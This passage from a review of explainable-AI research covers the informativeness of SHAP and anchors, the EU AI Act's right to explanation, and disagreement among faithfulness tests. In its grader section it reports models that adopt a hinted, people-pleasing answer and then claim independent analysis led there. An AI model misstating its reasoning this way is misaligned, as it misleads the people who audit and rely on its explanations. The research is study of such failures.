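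Like fidelity, the normalised gain depends on the mix of requests. With 25 of each kind, the same explanation would score 67%. Mayne and colleagues draw their related questions from real data to keep them realistic, but some features in real data usually occur together. To expose a missing cause, a question must separate it from the stated reason, such as a request with a receipt and an old purchase date, or a pair of nursing candidates with their genders swapped.

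## What these explanations can show in principle, and how far the tests can be trusted

Many of the errors described so far come from using too few queries, but more computing power alone would not fix some methods. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) assume that an explanation of a single answer contains no calculation errors and ask what it reveals about the model's other answers. They prove that, by their measure, SHAP explanations and most anchors reveal nothing about those answers unless the investigator already knows that the model is simple.

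### What counts as informative

Suppose an investigator knows only that a model belongs to some set of functions, such as all decision trees. The model's answer to one input rules out every function that answers differently, and an explanation of that answer rules out every function that would have a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the remaining functions form a less complex set than before.

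They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw n inputs at random, flip a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and find the function in the set that matches the labels best. The average result over many repetitions is the Rademacher complexity,

Rₙ(F) = average of [the largest value of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) for any f in F],

where σᵢ is the random label of input xᵢ. If all outputs are +1 or −1, a set that can fit any labels scores 1. A single function scores 0, since it agrees with random labels only half the time.

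In a small example, the refund model's more likely answer counts as +1 for approval and −1 for refusal, and we assume that the four combinations of receipt and recent date are equally common. The table gives the complexity for n = 1.

| What the investigator knows | Functions left | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 1 |
| The model refused a request with neither document | 8 | 0.75 |
| It also refuses every other request without a receipt | 4 | 0.5 |

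Each known answer leaves one fewer of the four combinations on which the functions could still fit a random label. The rule "no receipt: refuse" is informative because it fixes one more answer. The explanation "the model refused because its output was 'refuse'" is perfectly faithful, but it leaves the complexity at 0.75. Günther and colleagues use a similar tautology to show that faithfulness alone doesn't make an explanation useful.

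### Deep and shallow trees

The main results concern tables with numerical columns, such as a bank's list of loan applicants. Suppose the bank's model could be a decision tree of any depth, and SHAP explains its answer for one applicant. Apart from the model's average output, the calculation uses only inputs that share at least one exact value with this applicant, such as an income of £41,250. A deep enough tree can put any finite sample of other applicants into tiny leaves that avoid all those inputs, and can then give them any answers without changing the SHAP values. The trees consistent with these SHAP values can therefore fit random labels as well as all the trees together could, so the explanation is uninformative.

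The argument for anchors is similar. If a rule has a precision of 0.95, the model may give a different answer in 5% of the cases the rule covers. The model could still refuse every applicant in any finite sample, because they could all fall into leaves so small that they hardly affect this percentage. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 allows no such exceptions and is informative however complex the model is.

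SHAP becomes informative for large enough samples if we know that the tree is shallow. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves. If fitting a sample requires all eight, the sample largely determines the tree's output everywhere else, and the average output can take only a limited range of values. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the actual average, so we can calculate the average from them and the score. Knowing the average rules out some otherwise possible labellings. Imperfect anchors also become informative, because their precision restricts the tree in the same way.

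There are two kinds of remedy. A developer can guarantee that the model is simple, for example that it is a shallow tree or that its output changes smoothly. Or the explanation can cover a whole region of inputs, either as a perfect anchor does or through a guarantee that it changes only slowly around the applicant. Günther and colleagues prove that this second guarantee makes gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each feature, informative for any differentiable function with a limited slope.

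In practice, it is hard to certify that an anchor is perfect. If 100 random variants all keep the original answer, up to 3% of the other variants could still change it, at the usual 95% confidence level. Rorseth and colleagues' rules about retrieved documents come closer to perfect anchors because they allow no exceptions.

An anchor can be "uninformative" in Günther and colleagues' sense and still help a reader predict the model's answers. If an anchor has a precision of 0.95, a reader can use it to predict the model's answer to a random case it covers and be right 95% of the time. They count it as uninformative because it cannot rule out any pattern of answers on a particular finite sample. Their conclusion that nobody can deduce any tangible information from such explanations therefore goes too far for anchors. Their measure also only classifies explanations as informative or not, and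 they leave measuring how much information an explanation carries to future work.

### Language models and global rules

The proofs for deep trees depend on features with infinitely many possible values, whereas methods that score a prompt usually record only whether each part is present. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative when the features divide the inputs into a known, finite grid. The refund model's three yes-or-no features form a grid with eight cells, and the proof applies to samples of at least seven inputs. If each word of a 200-word prompt were a feature, the proof would require at least 2²⁰⁰ − 1 inputs, so the guarantee has no practical value there.

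The guarantee also requires that every combination of features can occur. In one of the paper's examples, two features always have the same value and the reader already knows the average output. The SHAP values then depend partly on the model's outputs for combinations that never occur, and they are uninformative even on a known grid. Receipts and recent dates in the refund example come close to this case.

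Investigators rarely have a useful guarantee that a language model is simple. The theorem is a reason not to generalise from the explanation of one answer, but it doesn't prove that every such explanation is uninformative. An investigator who can query the model again can also learn things the explanation leaves out.

The theorem also does not directly cover global rules, which draw on answers to many inputs. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) finds that algorithms can efficiently compute some global explanations with guarantees, even where the local versions are computationally hard. This result concerns how hard explanations are to compute, not how much they reveal. The paper also notes that a set of features sufficient to determine the model's answer for every input often includes nearly all the features.

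### The right to an explanation

These limits also matter legally. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that are based on certain high-risk AI systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. People who consider such a decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanation methods would be appropriate under the Act without additional information.

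The wording leaves room for disagreement, because an explanation can name the main elements of one decision without revealing how the model treats anyone else. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must also help people recognise violations of their rights and complain about them. To recognise discrimination, people usually need to know how the model would have treated a different person, and an uninformative explanation lacks that information.

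BEUC also cites *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer whom an algorithm had rated financially unreliable. The EU's Court of Justice ruled under data protection law that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually used. BEUC argues that this standard should guide Article 86 and asks the EU for guidelines.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act kept its general start date of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. But they postponed obligations to December 2027 for the high-risk systems that Article 86 covers, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports. It is unclear how much the right in Article 86 requires of companies before then.

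### One explanation, two verdicts

Even an explanation that could be informative in principle needs testing, and the result may depend on the test. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, checked whether the words that an attribution method ranks highest are enough to preserve a model's answer. They kept the top 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. The score is the share of the original signal that remains,

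(s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty)),

where s is the model's score for its original answer.

In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive", and an empty text scores 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so 79% of the signal remains. Other words might do just as well, so they repeat the test with 50 random sets of the same size. The chosen words beat 46 of them, a win rate of 92%. If random tokens fill the gaps instead, 39% of the signal remains and the win rate is 68%.

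The tests covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English data sets. The attributions came from attention weights and gradients, not from LIME or SHAP. The table shows the win rates of attention scores in four cases. The inference task is to decide how two sentences are logically related.

| Model and task | Other tokens deleted | Other tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
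| Llama 3.2 3B, inference | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, inference | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B, short film reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |

Basu and Chakraborty treat a win rate above 55% as positive evidence of faithfulness. Switching between deleting tokens and replacing them moved 5 of the 28 attention results across this threshold. For Llama 3.2 on the inference task, attention had a slightly higher win rate than gradients with deletion (86.4% against 83.7%) but a much lower one with replacement (42.6% against 83.4%). Deletion tended to give higher win rates on short texts and replacement on long ones, so neither is always the stricter test.

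With deletion, the attributions did worse than random words in 18 of 56 cases, most of which used gradients. In nine of these cases, the win rate was within five percentage points of 50%, roughly the margin of error in the paper's confidence intervals, so some of these results may be due to chance. Others are clear failures. In four short reviews, the gradient scores for Llama 3.1 8B ranked a word such as "a" above the adjectives and did worse than every random set of words.

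Random baselines also change the results for reasoning steps. Across 120 combinations of model, task and measure, the verdicts from ICE and an older benchmark, ERASER, differed 53 times on how much removing steps changes the answer. In 49 of these cases, only ERASER's verdict was positive. For Llama-70B on news topics, the raw score was 0.96, but removing the selected steps had a larger effect than removing only 36% of the random sets. Removing almost any text damaged the output, so the high raw score didn't show that the selected steps were especially important.

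Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both kinds of removal and treating the gap between the results as uncertainty. Agreement between the two is better evidence than either result alone, but both kinds keep the same few words and destroy the rest of the sentence, so they can be wrong in the same way. Choosing words that people find important doesn't solve the problem either. On the inference task, the win rates of three models were uncorrelated with how well the attributions matched the words annotators had marked.

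### Checking the tests against known cases

A test of faithfulness should give a faithful explanation a higher score than an unfaithful one. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) checked whether existing tests do this. They created pairs of explanations whose faithfulness they could control. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they told one copy of a model that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

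They measured how often each test scored the faithful explanation higher, for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and multi-step reasoning. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the range across the eight combinations of model and task.

| Test | What it does | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the chain of thought short | 0.286 | 0.752 |
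| Filler tokens | Replaces the chain with an ellipsis | 0.266 | 0.824 |
| Adding mistakes | Puts an error in the chain | 0.405 | 0.599 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the chain | 0.509 | 0.609 |
| CC-SHAP, for chains | Compares SHAP scores for the answer and the chain | 0.318 | 0.939 |
| CC-SHAP, for later explanations | Does the same for an explanation written after the answer | 0.345 | 0.898 |
| Simulatability | Checks whether the explanation helps predict the answer | 0.005 | 0.077 |
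| Counterfactual edits | Inserts a word and checks whether the explanation mentions it | 0 | 0 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable test, but it was significantly better than chance in only five of the eight combinations, and never by much. No test beat chance on multi-step reasoning. Larger Qwen models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, showed no consistent improvement on the four tests that Zaman and Srivastava repeated.

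The scores near zero are misleading because simulatability and counterfactual edits usually give both explanations the same score, and ties count as failures. A yes-or-no version of the filler-token test scored 0.008 on Qwen's fact-checking questions, while the version based on probabilities scored 0.824. Ties are especially likely for simulatability because both explanations support the same answer. The low simulatability score therefore isn't evidence against the gains Mayne and colleagues measured, which concern predictions about related questions.

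Some of the known cases are also less certain than others. Zaman and Srivastava checked their edits by measuring whether each model assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability. The models nearly always did for facts, but less than half the time for analogies, perhaps because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. CC-SHAP's highest score, 0.939, comes from the analogy task, so it may not show that the test works.

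### Three graders, three rates

Hint tests can also disagree because someone has to decide whether a chain of thought discloses the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic graders to the same 10,276 chains from *Lie to Me*, in which a hint had changed the answer. The first grader searches for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second runs the same search, then has three language models vote on the chains where it finds nothing. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judges whether the chain presents the hint as a reason for the answer.

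| Model | Text patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The panel ranks Qwen3.5-27B as the most faithful of the 12 models, but Claude ranks it seventh. OLMo-3.1-32B is ninth in the panel's ranking and third in Claude's. Differences in disclosure rates between studies with different graders may therefore reflect the graders more than the models.

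The gap was largest for hints that invite a model to please someone, where the panel found disclosure in 97.3% of chains and Claude found it in 53.9%. A typical chain mentions that a professor suggested B, then claims that careful analysis also leads to B. Young considers both verdicts defensible, because the chain mentions the hint but does not give it as the reason. The appropriate verdict depends on the purpose. A mention is enough to alert an auditor to the hint. But in these cases the model had switched to the hinted answer, so a chain that credits independent analysis probably misstates the cause.

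Some of the disagreement may be error. Claude counted the phrase "expected format" as a reference to an answer hidden in metadata, which is a generous reading, and Young had no human labels to settle such cases. All three graders had only the text, so they could judge what a reasoning chain presents as a reason, but not whether the answer depended on that reason.

### Random answers and planted rules

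Sampling adds uncertainty to all of these tests. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a single run is not definitive evidence of faithfulness, because a model's explanations and answers both vary between runs. Suppose an investigator removes the date from a complete refund request and compares one sampled answer before and after. The two answers differ 66% of the time, so the test misses the date's effect about a third of the time. When the investigator instead removes the polite wording, which has no effect, the two answers still differ 18% of the time because of sampling. With 20 answers to each version, the date's effect would be about five times its standard error.

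Reading the probabilities directly avoids this problem only if the model answers immediately. If it writes a chain of thought first, the probabilities depend on which chain it happens to write. Setting the temperature to zero, as Young did, reduces the randomness, but the results then describe the model at that setting, and its users may have a different one.

*The Query Channel* (2026) treats methods such as LIME and SHAP as communication over a noisy line. Each altered prompt yields limited information, and if the explanation requires more than the queries supply, the chance of recovering it exactly falls towards zero. For example, identifying which 5 words out of 200 matter takes about 31 bits, so it needs at least 32 yes-or-no answers, each providing at most one bit. If 30% of the answers are randomly reversed, each provides only about 0.12 bits, and the minimum rises to roughly 260.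 The paper also finds that the regressions behind LIME and SHAP can fail even when the queries contain enough information.

Planted rules let experimenters check explanations without relying on a grader's interpretation or on one way of removing text. In Sovrano's experiment, the condition that triggered each instruction was known, so it was possible to check whether an extracted rule matched it. The edited facts about Rihanna apply the same idea to tests of faithfulness. Planted rules could also help settle the disagreements that ICE found. For example, experimenters could train a classifier to call every review that mentions "Tuesday" positive, then check which kind of removal correctly identifies that word as important.

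Planted rules are easier to find than the causes of a model's ordinary behaviour, partly because experimenters choose them from a small set of possibilities. Under Günther and colleagues' measure, this kind of prior knowledge about what to look for can make an otherwise uninformative explanation informative.
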